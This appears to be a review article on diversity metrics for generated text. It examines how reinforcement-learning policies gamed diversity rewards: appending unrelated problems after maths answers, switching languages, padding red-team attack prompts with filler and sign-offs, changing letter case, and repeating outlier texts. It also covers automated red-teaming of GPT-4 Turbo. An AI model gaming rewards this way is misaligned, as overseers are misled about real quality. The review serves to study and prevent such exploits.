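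BERTScore is partly sensitive to changes in numbers. When Huang and colleagues changed the number in a sentence by random amounts, the smallest change got a higher score than the largest in 92% of cases. But when they compared pairs across different sentences, using rule-based changes such as an extra decimal or a shifted date, BERTScore ordered the pairs correctly only 48% of the time, no better than chance. This harder test is also more relevant to diversity metrics, which average over many such pairs. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives a similar example, in which changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" moved BERTScore by 0.28%, although the example comes from a search for edits that the metric would miss.

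How sensitive a sentence encoder is to negation depends on its training data. In the fact-checking experiment, adding one negation to a claim raised MAP by 0.2 points for mpnet and lowered it by 27.2 points for sentence-t5-large. Magomere and colleagues attribute the difference to training on pairs of contradictory sentences, which teaches encoders like Sentence-T5 to separate a statement from its denial. This separation hurts fact-checking, where both versions of a claim need the same fact-check, but it helps a diversity metric, which should detect the change in meaning that the "robust" encoders miss. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which tests encoders on controlled changes of meaning, also ranks sentence-t5-large first and reports that negations and antonyms often confuse encoders in general.

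Goel and colleagues tested for both kinds of error at once. They compared each document with a summary of it and six altered versions, three with superficial changes such as typos and three with changes of meaning such as negations. A metric passed the test for a document only if it rated the superficial versions most similar to the original, the summary less similar, and the versions with a changed meaning least similar. The best of the five encoders, gemini-embedding-001, passed for 32% of documents, and the worst, text-embedding-3-small, for 1%. Levenshtein ratio, which only counts the character edits between two texts, passed for 33%.

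Those figures overstate the problem with typos. A long document with a few negations added still shares nearly all its words and subjects with the original, so almost any encoder will place it closer to the original than it places a short summary. Most of the failures therefore probably come from changes of meaning that moved the embedding too little, and far fewer from typos that moved it too much.

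## What have optimisers done when rewarded for low similarity?

A policy can learn by trial and error during training which edits lower similarity. At least four groups of researchers have reported this since 2023. Their accounts are short, often a few sentences and an example or two in an appendix, and none includes a count of how often the policy made such edits.

### A second problem after the answer

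Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, describe the clearest case. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards the group for the volume that its embeddings span. Near-copies span almost no volume. Let $L$ be the matrix of cosine similarities between the responses, $L_{-i}$ the same matrix without response $i$, and $I$ the identity matrix. On top of its quality reward, response $i$ earns

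$$\alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume, and adding $I$ prevents the logarithm from running off to minus infinity when two responses are identical.

With $\alpha = 1$ and groups of four, the usual settings, four identical solutions each earn a diversity reward of about 0.22. If each solution gets different filler and all the cosines fall to 0.5, as in the toy model with equal weights, each response earns about 0.56 out of a possible 0.69, two and a half times as much for the same solution.

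Chen and colleagues tried the method on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. At first the quality reward was an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so text after the answer did not lower it. The policy learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant material.

In one of the two printed examples, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the question is how many coins she has in total. The response correctly calculates that she has 40 silver coins and 110 coins in total. It then moves on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of the sum of the powers of 5 from $5^1$ to $5^{2005}$ and starts to solve it.

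To fix this, Chen and colleagues multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that an off-topic response would get little reward for being different. The policy still appended text, but the text now had a superficial connection to the prompt. In the other printed example, Bobby takes a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks a day, and the response correctly calculates that these add up to 5 hours over five days. The response then adds a new problem about Bobby's dog, which needs a two-minute walk for every meal, and calculates 14 minutes of walking for seven meals. The new problem also repeats the original instruction to think step by step, which probably makes the response more similar to the prompt.

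The toy model suggests that the repair was too weak in any case. If the prompt points in the same direction as the solution, unrelated filler of equal weight lowers the similarity between prompt and response from 1 to 0.71. The product is 0.71 × 0.56, or about 0.40, which is still nearly twice the 0.22 for plain copies. Filler about Bobby lowers the similarity to the prompt less, but additions on a single theme also resemble each other more, so it isn't clear from this arithmetic which kind of filler scores higher.

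The response in the dog example contains two final answers in the required format, 5 and 14. The checker presumably read the first, since it would have marked the response wrong if it had read the last.

Chen and colleagues do not report how common the appended problems were or compare the policy with the same model trained without a diversity reward. That comparison matters because language models sometimes continue from one exercise to the next anyway, as textbooks do, so the diversity reward may have strengthened an existing tendency. The additions changed from unrelated to related after the repair, which suggests that the reward shaped them, but the evidence is weak because there is only one example from before the repair and one from after. The exploit did not appear when a reward model scored the whole response, and Chen and colleagues used such a model for their main results.

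### Reflections and foreign languages

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports similar behaviour under a reward for unusual wording. The paper's main method, DARLING, relies on an equivalence classifier, a model that decides whether two texts count as the same answer. To find out whether a simpler measure would do, the researchers also trained models with

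$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{\text{number of 4-grams that occur only in } y_i}{\text{total number of 4-grams in } y_i}$$

where the comparison is with the other responses to the same prompt. They multiplied this score by the quality reward. For mathematics problems the quality reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earned nothing however unusual its wording.

A correct answer could still earn more reward with padding. Suppose a solution contains 200 4-grams, 60 of which occur in no other response, so its diversity score is 0.30. If the policy adds text containing another 200 4-grams that occur in no other response, the score rises to 260/400, or 0.65. Switching languages is even more efficient, because a solution in Spanish shares almost no 4-grams with one in English apart from those in the formulas.

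According to the paper, the policy, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, often wrote in a different language or added reflections on the difficulty of the problem. In the printed example, it gives its final answer, 8, and then adds comments that don't help solve the problem, covering which parts were tough, what was learned, which similar problems might come up and how to rate this one's difficulty.

The researchers noticed the additions when they read the outputs to explain a disappointing result. On four sets of competition problems, the model trained with the diversity reward averaged 22.49% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 23.40% for a model trained on correctness alone. The difference is small, three of the four sets have only 30 problems each, and on one of those the model with the diversity reward did better. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts was also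 slightly higher, at 54.46% against 53.42%. These accuracy figures are weak evidence of harm. The researchers give no measure of how frequent the padding was beyond the word "often".

The same 4-gram reward did better on open-ended requests, where a reward model judged the quality of the whole response. The researchers measured a distinct count, the number of groups left after a classifier merges equivalent answers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the count rose from 2.28 after training on quality alone to 3.59 with the 4-gram reward. So rewarding unusual wording produced some real variety, though less than the model had before this training (5.28). The share of distinct 4-grams rose only from 94.05% to 95.63%.

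Mathematics may be especially prone to padding because correct solutions to a problem have much in common, and finding a new one is hard. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) makes the related point that a diversity reward is considerably easier to earn than a correctness reward, especially on hard problems. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that policies can exploit a diversity-only objective with irrelevant, malformed, needlessly long or superficially different responses, and its reward penalises excessive length and the wrong language. The paper presents this exploitation as a risk to guard against, which is weaker evidence than observing it in a training run.

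### OpenAI's red-teaming study of 2024

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had already encountered this problem in red teaming. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, both of which OpenAI has long since replaced. A language model first listed many different goals for an attack, and the attacker then learned to write prompts for each goal.

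The goals were supposed to supply content diversity, but prompts for different goals still tended to follow the same pattern. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make several attempts at each goal, and rewarded every new attempt $p_T$ for differing from the most similar earlier one:

$$R_{\text{Div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T} \cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

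The vector $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is an attack's embedding with the goal taken out. To compute it, they embedded the example prompts for all the goals in a batch, found the space these embeddings span, and subtracted from each attack's embedding the part that lies in this space. What remains is the "style subspace", which they hoped would capture the attack's style or tactics.

The subtraction makes small edits count for much more. In the toy model, two attempts at the same goal with different styles have the embeddings $g + w t_1$ and $g + w t_2$. At $w = 0.5$ their cosine is 0.8 and their distance is 0.2. Subtracting $g$ leaves only the $t_1$ and $t_2$ parts, which are at right angles, so the distance rises to 1. If the attempts differ only in a friendly sign-off, the sign-off determines the whole score.

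Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker could easily increase measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, and that the resulting attacks were less meaningfully different. To discourage this, they multiplied the reward by a length penalty that falls from about 1 at a length of 100 to about 0.5 at 200 and stays there. They also wanted short attacks because ordinary users are more likely to stumble on them.

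This length penalty may not have removed the incentive to add filler. The attacker's total reward is the product of four factors: success, similarity to the example prompt (on the first attempt only), diversity (on later attempts) and length. Beutel and colleagues compare each diversity score with the batch average and pass the result through a steep S-shaped function before multiplying. If the standard deviation in the batch is 0.1, an attempt one standard deviation below the average gets a factor of about 0.08, and an average attempt gets 0.5. Filler that closed this gap would multiply the reward by more than six, while the length penalty could at most halve it. It is unknown whether the attacker took advantage of this, because the paper reports neither the lengths of the attacks nor a run without the penalty, and the trained baselines had the penalty too.

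The diversity scores, on the other hand, are measurements. Beutel and colleagues trained each method three times and averaged the scores over ten attempts per goal. These are the results for attacks meant to draw unsafe responses from the target; higher diversity scores mean more variety:

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
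| Reward for success only | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Goals and example prompts | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Multi-step, overall diversity reward | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Multi-step, style diversity reward | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

Each multi-step attacker scored higher than the other on the measure it was trained to increase. The gap in overall diversity, 0.15 against 0.14, is well within the variation between runs, but the gap in style diversity is larger. Beutel and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the method works as intended. But the same pattern would appear if each attacker had learned only how to raise its own metric, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the variety a reader would notice.

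The curiosity baseline uses the Self-BLEU and cosine rewards of Hong and colleagues, with comparisons limited to the last ten batches. Its overall diversity score is four times that of the attacker trained only for success, but Beutel and colleagues found its outputs "fairly uniform to the human eye". In the printed samples, the curiosity attacker produced the same text for two unrelated goals, and only the ending changed between the first attempt and the last. The judgement that the outputs are uniform comes from reading some examples, without a panel of raters. The metric did, however, rank the curiosity attacker below all the newer methods.

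Part of the mismatch between scores and impressions may come from what the scores compare. Beutel and colleagues compared the attacks at each step, which have different goals, and then averaged over the steps, so an attacker could repeat itself word for word at every step without lowering its score. In their tests with harmless instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, the attacker without a multi-step reward scored 0.21 for overall diversity and 0.56 for style, while the attacker with the overall diversity reward scored 0.20 and 0.50. However, Beutel and colleagues report from the examples that the attacker without the multi-step reward mostly repeated the same attack from step to step.

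The multi-step reward increased diversity on the unsafe-response task, but attacks achieved their assigned goal only 3% of the time with it, compared with 15% without it. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attackers mostly optimised for the other half of the success reward, a general moderation score, and very little for the specific goals. The rise in measured diversity therefore didn't come from covering the goals better.

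In the harmless examples, the attacker's goals include getting the target to name the capital of Australia or to include a link. Over ten attempts, the attacker trained with the style reward rewords its request and changes its tone. It adds "thanks" or "cheers" at the end, writes "ur" for "your", and uses slang such as "no cap", but the request stays much the same. Beutel and colleagues wanted variety in style, so this is partly what they asked for, though edits such as a different sign-off are hardly new tactics.

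### The same text in capitals

Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, reports a policy that learned to vary letter case. Kassem wanted to stop language models from reciting their training data. Three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, were each given 50 tokens from the middle of a training passage. The reward was higher the less the model's continuation resembled the true next 50 tokens. The three rewards tried were 100 minus the BLEU score, the same quantity combined with a measure of fluency, and one that favoured low BERTScore.

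The policy first produced the same continuation in a different case, such as all capitals or all lower case. Later it changed single words or numbers, then several words at once, and eventually it rephrased or replaced whole phrases, which was the intended behaviour. After too much training it sometimes produced question marks or repeated one word. Kassem also mentions white space as a shortcut the models could learn.

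Kassem says that the change of case "did not reduce similarity", but under a case-sensitive BLEU a copy in capitals would score close to zero and receive nearly the full reward. Earlier research had shown that memorized text can pass checks for memorization if it is written in capitals, and Kassem wanted a reward that dealt with this. Perhaps the program lower-cased the texts before scoring, so capitals didn't raise the reward and the policy stopped producing them. Kassem might also have meant similarity of content. Kassem doesn't say which of the three rewards was in use, or how many outputs showed the change of case.

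In the paper, increasing training from 8 to 16 epochs for the smallest model with the BLEU reward raised average dissimilarity from 71.8 to 87.8 out of 100. It also raised perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well, from 4.43 to 6.55. These results fit the account that the policy drifts towards odd text, but they can't confirm the earlier stage with capitals.

Kassem's reward also compared each output with one fixed text, so capitals could raise the reward every time. Under a reward for the diversity of a set, capitals raise it only if other outputs keep a different style. Kassem's run is therefore evidence that policies produce changes of case, but only indirect evidence of how they would behave under a diversity reward.

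Apparently, no published training run has shown an optimiser adding filler at the start of a text. In the two mathematics studies the additions came after the answer, and Beutel and colleagues don't specify where the arbitrary text went. The claim that a varied opening would raise a diversity score rests on the calculations for BLEU and embeddings and on the experiments with inserted mock Latin. Training a policy to solve problems also favours putting filler last. Chen and colleagues limited GSM8K responses to 256 tokens, so a policy that wrote a long preamble could have run out of space for the answer and missed the outcome reward.

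## Can the way distances are averaged be exploited too?

Surface edits and filler raise a diversity score by changing the distances between individual texts. But a set's score also depends on how the metric combines those distances, and a policy can exploit this step even if every distance is accurate. Most of the rewards described so far average the distances. An average can stay high despite a lot of repetition if the store of earlier texts is long, or if the texts fall into a few groups that are far apart.

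### Repeating an outlier

Suppose that a policy has written 1,000 texts, and its reward for the next one is minus the average cosine similarity to all of them. The store contains 100 copies of one unusual text, which has a similarity of only 0.1 to each of the other 900. Yet another copy would have an average similarity of

$$\frac{900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 1}{1000} = 0.19$$

A new text with a similarity of 0.3 to everything in the store has an average similarity of 0.3, so the policy gets a higher reward for writing the outlier a 101st time. This remains true until copies of the outlier make up about 22% of the store, which takes about 257 copies if there are 900 other texts and about 2,570 if there are 9,000.

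Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, identified this flaw in the curiosity reward of Hong and colleagues. They worked out what a policy loses by repeating its last text. If that text had an average similarity of $\bar{s}$ to the $t$ texts before it, an exact repeat changes the reward by

$$-\frac{1 - \bar{s}}{t + 1}$$

The first repeat of the outlier lowers its score by 0.08 when the store holds ten other texts, but by only 0.0009 when it holds a thousand. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker wrote 512,000 prompts. If the store kept them all, a repeat near the end could lower the score by at most 0.000004.

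Hong and colleagues give a formula that sums over the store, whereas Zhao and colleagues analyse an average. The choice doesn't affect which text earns the higher reward at a given moment. In the example, the sums are 190 for the outlier and 300 for the new text, so the outlier still earns the higher reward.

If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine between a text and the store of earlier texts equals the dot product of the text's vector and the store's average vector. The earlier texts therefore affect the reward only through their average, however varied they were, and the reward is highest when the new text's vector points directly away from that average. Zhao and colleagues plotted the average embedding of the attacker's prompts at each training step, reduced to two dimensions. Under Hong and colleagues' reward, the averages moved mostly in one direction, while those from DiveR-CT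 covered the space more evenly. This fits the argument, although averages per step can't show how often the policy repeated a prompt.

The Self-BLEU term in the same reward doesn't have this weakness. BLEU accepts a match with any earlier text, so a single copy in the store gives an exact repeat the worst possible score. A policy that receives both rewards can therefore score well on both by repeatedly rewording the same outlying idea. Its outputs would then vary in form but not in content, which the cosine term was supposed to prevent.

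### Comparing with the nearest texts only

DiveR-CT compares a new text $x$ only with its $k$ nearest neighbours, the earlier texts most similar to it:

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_k(x)} \cos(x, x')$$

Zhao and colleagues set $k$ to 16. In the example above, the 16 nearest neighbours of another copy are all copies, so its average similarity is 1, and the new text, at 0.3, scores as more diverse. The outlier now scores as less diverse than the new text after four copies, because its average similarity is then (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.1)/16 = 0.325, and the length of the store no longer matters. Beutel and colleagues compared each attack only with the most similar earlier attempt, which is in effect $k = 1$.

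To test the method, Zhao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 attacker three times with each reward. DiveR-CT differs from the method of Hong and colleagues in another respect too: it stops rewarding extra toxicity once a response passes a threshold, which gives the attacker less reason to return to its most toxic prompts. Besides the mean embedding distance, they report the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different texts in a set:

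$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of texts. Two groups of 50 identical texts have a Vendi score of 2 if the two groups' embeddings are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues computed the score on 1,000 prompts, but all the values they print are below 1, the lowest value the formula allows, so they presumably divided by 1,000. The table below reverses that division. In each run in the table, about 68% or 69% of the attacks succeeded.

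| Attacker | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 84 ± 4 |
| DiveR-CT, whole history | 0.411 ± 0.012 | 117 ± 9 |
| DiveR-CT, 16 nearest | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 123 ± 12 |
| DiveR-CT, 1 nearest | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 113 ± 1 |

DiveR-CT also scored higher than the earlier method at two other levels of attack success. When about 87% of attacks succeeded, its Vendi score was 110 against 76, and when somewhat under half succeeded, it was 128 against 83. But the nearest-neighbour reward seems to explain only a small part of the gain. DiveR-CT scored 117 with the old average over the whole history and 123 with the nearest-neighbour reward, a difference well within the uncertainty. There is better evidence that using the 16 nearest neighbours helps the method of Hong and colleagues. That method scored 83 without them and 102 with them, at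 roughly similar success rates of 44% and 48%. However, the reward's weight on toxicity also differed, at 0.3 without the neighbours and 0.4 with them.

The whole-history version had the highest mean embedding distance of the four, which is unsurprising because its reward was a similar average. It would have ranked first in a comparison that used only this metric.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on a diversity metric. They fine-tuned copies of the target model to refuse the attacks each method had found, then tried other collections of attacks on them. The copies trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted best. So some of the added variety was probably useful, though this test doesn't separate the two changes either.

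Nearest-neighbour distances are less suitable for comparing finished sets. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, discuss a measure that adds up each item's distance to its closest neighbour. A set of 16 texts that expresses eight different ideas, each in two identical texts, scores zero because every text has a copy. A set with 15 copies of one text and a single different one scores higher.

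### A few distant clusters

Averaging distances over all pairs has a different weakness, which is that a set containing a duplicate can score higher than a set without one. If two of three texts are identical and the third's embedding is at right angles to theirs, the cosine distances are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. Three different texts with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5 have a mean distance of only 0.5.

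Larger sets don't solve this. If a policy writes two texts with orthogonal embeddings 50 times each, the mean cosine distance over all pairs is 0.505, slightly more than for 100 different texts with pairwise cosines of 0.5. Similar averages can therefore come from a couple of very different ideas or from many moderately different ones.

Maximizing the average distance between points pushes them to the edge and leaves the middle empty. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example of 16 points in a square, the average is highest, at 0.91, when four points coincide in each corner. Spreading the points over the whole square lowers it to 0.71.

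Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) had raised the same objection in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, which studies populations of agents that learn side by side. They wanted the agents to behave differently from one another, and they described each agent by the actions it takes in a sample of states. In their small example, the five best ways to act correspond to the four corners and the centre of a square. A population that covers all five has a mean distance between agents of 1.93. If the agent in the centre instead copies one in a corner, the mean rises to 2.05, even though one solution is now missing.

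### Measuring volume

Parker-Holder and colleagues proposed the determinant of the similarity matrix as a replacement for the mean. For two texts with cosine $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. This is the squared area of the parallelogram that their vectors span, which is 1 at right angles and 0 for copies. Three texts span a slanted box, and its squared volume is

$$\det(L) = 1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$$

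where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three cosines in the matrix $L$. If two of the texts are identical, the box is flat and the determinant is 0, no matter how remote the third text is. With three cosines of 0.5, the determinant is 0.5. The determinant thus ranks the two sets of three correctly where the mean did not.

The box is also flat if one vector is a mixture of the others. Suppose two texts have vectors at right angles, and a third text combines them, so that its vector points halfway between theirs. The three texts differ, with a mean distance of 0.53, but the determinant is 0 because the third vector adds no new direction. The name "determinantal diversity" comes from determinantal point processes, which randomly select sets with probability proportional to their determinants.

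However, the determinant has flaws too. It is 0 whenever a set contains two exact copies, regardless of the other texts, and whenever there are more texts than the embedding has dimensions. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that it can even rise when two items become more alike. For three items with pairwise cosines of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, it is 0.278, but if the 0.2 increases to 0.3, it is 0.312.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three conditions for a good diversity measure: it should rise whenever any distance grows, a duplicate should always be worse than a new item, and small changes in distance should have small effects. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three. The mean distance fails the second condition, while the determinant and the Vendi score fail the first two. They constructed two measures that meet all three conditions, but both take too long to compute except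 on small sets.

The identity matrix $I$ that Chen and colleagues add to $L$ in Diversity Quality Optimization, to keep the logarithm finite, also weakens the protection against clusters:

| Three texts | Mean distance | $\det(L)$ | $\det(L + I)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Two copies, one text at right angles | 0.67 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| Pairwise cosines of 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 5.75 |
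| Pairwise cosines of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| All at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

With the identity added, three different texts with cosines of 0.7 score below the set with a duplicate. Cosines that high are not unusual for answers to the same question, so the exploit may well still work in practice.

Adding less than the full identity matrix moves the score closer to the pure determinant, but Chen and colleagues found that adding too little lowered response quality. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, adding only a tenth of the matrix raised the share of distinct 4-grams from 0.69 to 0.96 but lowered the quality score of a single response from 6.56 to 3.44. Adding half worked better, with 0.83 for distinct 4-grams and 6.72 for quality.

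*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a determinant to reward agents for varied sequences of actions, and adds only 0.0001 to the diagonal. Each sequence's reward is the ratio of the determinant with it to the determinant without it, which measures how far the sequence departs from what the others already cover. If the group's determinant falls to $10^{-10}$ or below, the program uses the mean dissimilarity instead. Each redundant copy multiplies the determinant by roughly 0.0001, so three copies are enough to make the program switch, and the most repetitive groups are again rewarded by an average.

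### Recommending a city

Chen and colleagues compared the mean and the determinant on a task where anyone can count the different answers. They asked a model to recommend a city to visit and give a short reason. One version had trained on a quality reward alone, another also on the mean pairwise distance, and a third on the determinant instead of the mean. They then sampled 100 answers from each:

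| Reward in training | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and mean distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, and seven others once each |

The determinant version named eleven cities, but seven of them came up only once and Budapest accounted for 45 answers. The mean-distance version named four cities, and two of them accounted for 85 answers. The chance that two randomly drawn answers name different cities is 6% for the quality-only model, 63% with the mean distance and 71% with the determinant. By this calculation, adding either diversity reward made far more difference than replacing the mean with the determinant.

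Chen and colleagues attribute the concentration on two cities to the cluster effect, since two widely separated groups are enough to produce a high mean distance. The counts fit this explanation, but New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South and don't look like opposite extremes. The embeddings also covered the reasons for each choice, which might have differed more than the cities did, but the paper doesn't report how far apart the two groups were. There was only one model for each reward, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

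### Filler and the similarity matrix

A better rule for combining distances can penalize exact copies, but it cannot distinguish disguised copies from different texts with the same pairwise distances. In the toy filler model, three copies of a text with different filler of equal weight have pairwise cosines of 0.5. Three texts with different ideas can have the same cosines, and therefore the same similarity matrix, so both sets have a mean distance of 0.5 and a determinant of 0.5. Any rule that uses only this matrix must score the two sets equally. That includes the two measures that satisfy all the conditions of Mironov and Prokhorenkova, who define diversity as a function of the pairwise distances alone.

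Tiny edits can even increase a determinant-based reward more than they increase the mean distance. Filler with a weight of only 0.1 raises the mean distance between three copies from 0 to 0.01, but it moves the logarithm of the determinant from minus infinity to about −8. Adding the identity matrix shrinks this jump to about 0.015, but heavier filler still raises the reward. A policy trained with this form of the reward learned to append new problems to its GSM8K answers.

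## Do the scores track the variety that people see?

Researchers usually test a text metric by comparing its scores with human judgments. For diversity, this assumes that people can judge it reliably, which nobody had established when Tevet and Berant began their study. They therefore tested both metrics and human raters on sets of texts whose diversity depended on a setting they controlled, and measured how well each score recovered that setting. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a score puts the sets in the same order as the setting and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

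### Varying the temperature

In the simpler test, Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature of the language model that wrote the texts. The model nearly always picks the most probable next word at a low temperature and picks improbable words more often at a high one. They generated sets of ten texts, using 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, for three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt. For a story about a fire next door, most of the endings at a temperature of 0.25 read "It was a fire." The endings at 1.1 included "It turned out to be a mechanic."

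Crowdworkers rated the diversity of 200 sets per task on a scale from 1 to 5, with ten ratings for each set. The correlations with temperature were:

| Score | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n (average for *n* from 1 to 5) | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

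N-gram counts tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did. Tevet and Berant take this as a hint that temperature mostly makes superficial changes to a text. That may be right, but the gap could have other causes. Text generated at high temperatures is often garbled, and in pilot experiments people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality. The crowdworkers were told to ignore quality, but that is hard to do. When they compared two sets instead of rating one, their correlations with temperature rose to between 0.87 and 0.89, level with the automatic metrics.

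The result also depends on the type of correlation. Spearman's measures only whether two quantities put items in the same order, while Pearson's measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. For the replies, an n-gram score had a Pearson correlation of only 0.60 with temperature, compared with 0.77 for human judgments, because the n-gram score was already high at low temperatures.

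### Varying the content

For the harder test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to each prompt and made the content as different as they could. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, which gave a second set with varied wording and a single message. Tevet and Berant collected 100 sets of each kind per task. Besides the correlation, they report how many sets a score would classify correctly with the best possible cut-off (in brackets below), where guessing would get half of them right:

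| Score | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| BERTScore | 0.59 (77%) | 0.49 (74%) | 0.40 (69%) |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| Human raters | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |

These correlations can't be compared directly with the ones for temperature, because the setting now has only two values. A score that separated the two kinds of set perfectly, with no ties, would have a correlation of about 0.87. People's scores came close to that for story endings, but were only slightly better than Sentence-BERT for replies.

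BERTScore did barely better than distinct-n on two of the three tasks, even though it is designed to recognize paraphrases. It compares texts token by token, which may be why an embedding of the whole sentence works better here.

Tevet and Berant also asked some raters about variety of form. These ratings should have had almost no correlation with whether a set's content was varied, since the writers had tried to vary their wording in both kinds of set. The correlation was 0.35 for story endings and 0.40 for prompt completions, but 0.56 for replies, not far below the 0.63 for diversity in general. Either the sets with varied content were also more varied in form, or the raters couldn't judge form separately from content. Tevet and Berant conclude that people do not rate the separate aspects of diversity effectively.

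Some of the automatic metrics' success may therefore have come from differences in wording. To remove these differences, Tevet and Berant built McDiv, a collection of 6,000 sets, and selected half of it so that distinct-n would be useless. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of high-content and low-content sets from each group. Across the three tasks, BERTScore's correlations fell from 0.54–0.60 on the full collection to 0.33–0.35 on the selected half. Sentence-BERT's correlations fell less, from 0.68–0.80 to 0.53–0.73. On random samples from the selected half, human raters' correlations were 0.70–0.84, about 0.1 higher than Sentence-BERT's on every task.

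In the temperature test, some workers rated the similarity of each pair of replies instead of the diversity of the whole set. Their averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with temperature, compared with 0.81 for ratings of whole sets, and cost three times as much to collect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the workers who rated pairs saw sets of five replies and the others saw sets of ten.

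### Paraphrases and nonsense

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested twelve metrics on sentences written by language models. In their main task, a model receives a few words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch", and writes everyday sentences that contain all of them. They had the model write four sentences for each group of words, then replaced some with paraphrases of others. They also made three kinds of bad set: grammatical nonsense, sentences with their nouns and pronouns swapped, and sentences with all their words in random order.

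For the sets from GPT-4-turbo, the average scores were as follows, with higher values meaning more diverse. The letters stand for sentences and the asterisks for paraphrases:

| Set | 1 − Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| A, A\*, B, C | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| A, A\*, B, B\* | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| A, A\*, A\*\*, B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
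| Nonsense | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Nouns shuffled | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| All words shuffled | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

All three scores fall when paraphrases replace new sentences. Going from four different sentences to two lowers the Self-BLEU score by a fifth and the mean embedding distance by about a third. The nearest-neighbour score is lowest when every sentence has a paraphrase, which is the weakness that Mironov and Prokhorenkova pointed out. Entropy-2 measures how evenly a set's word pairs are distributed. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, it rose from 9.52 for the four different sentences to 9.66 for the set with three versions of one sentence, although they write that every metric fell with more paraphrasing.

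The metrics differ more on the bad sets. Random word order destroys nearly all shared n-grams and brings the Self-BLEU score close to its maximum, but it hardly changes the embedding distance. Grammatical nonsense increases the embedding distance by more than half but adds almost nothing to the Self-BLEU score. So random-looking text can score as diverse on either kind of metric, but the kind of text that does so is different for each.

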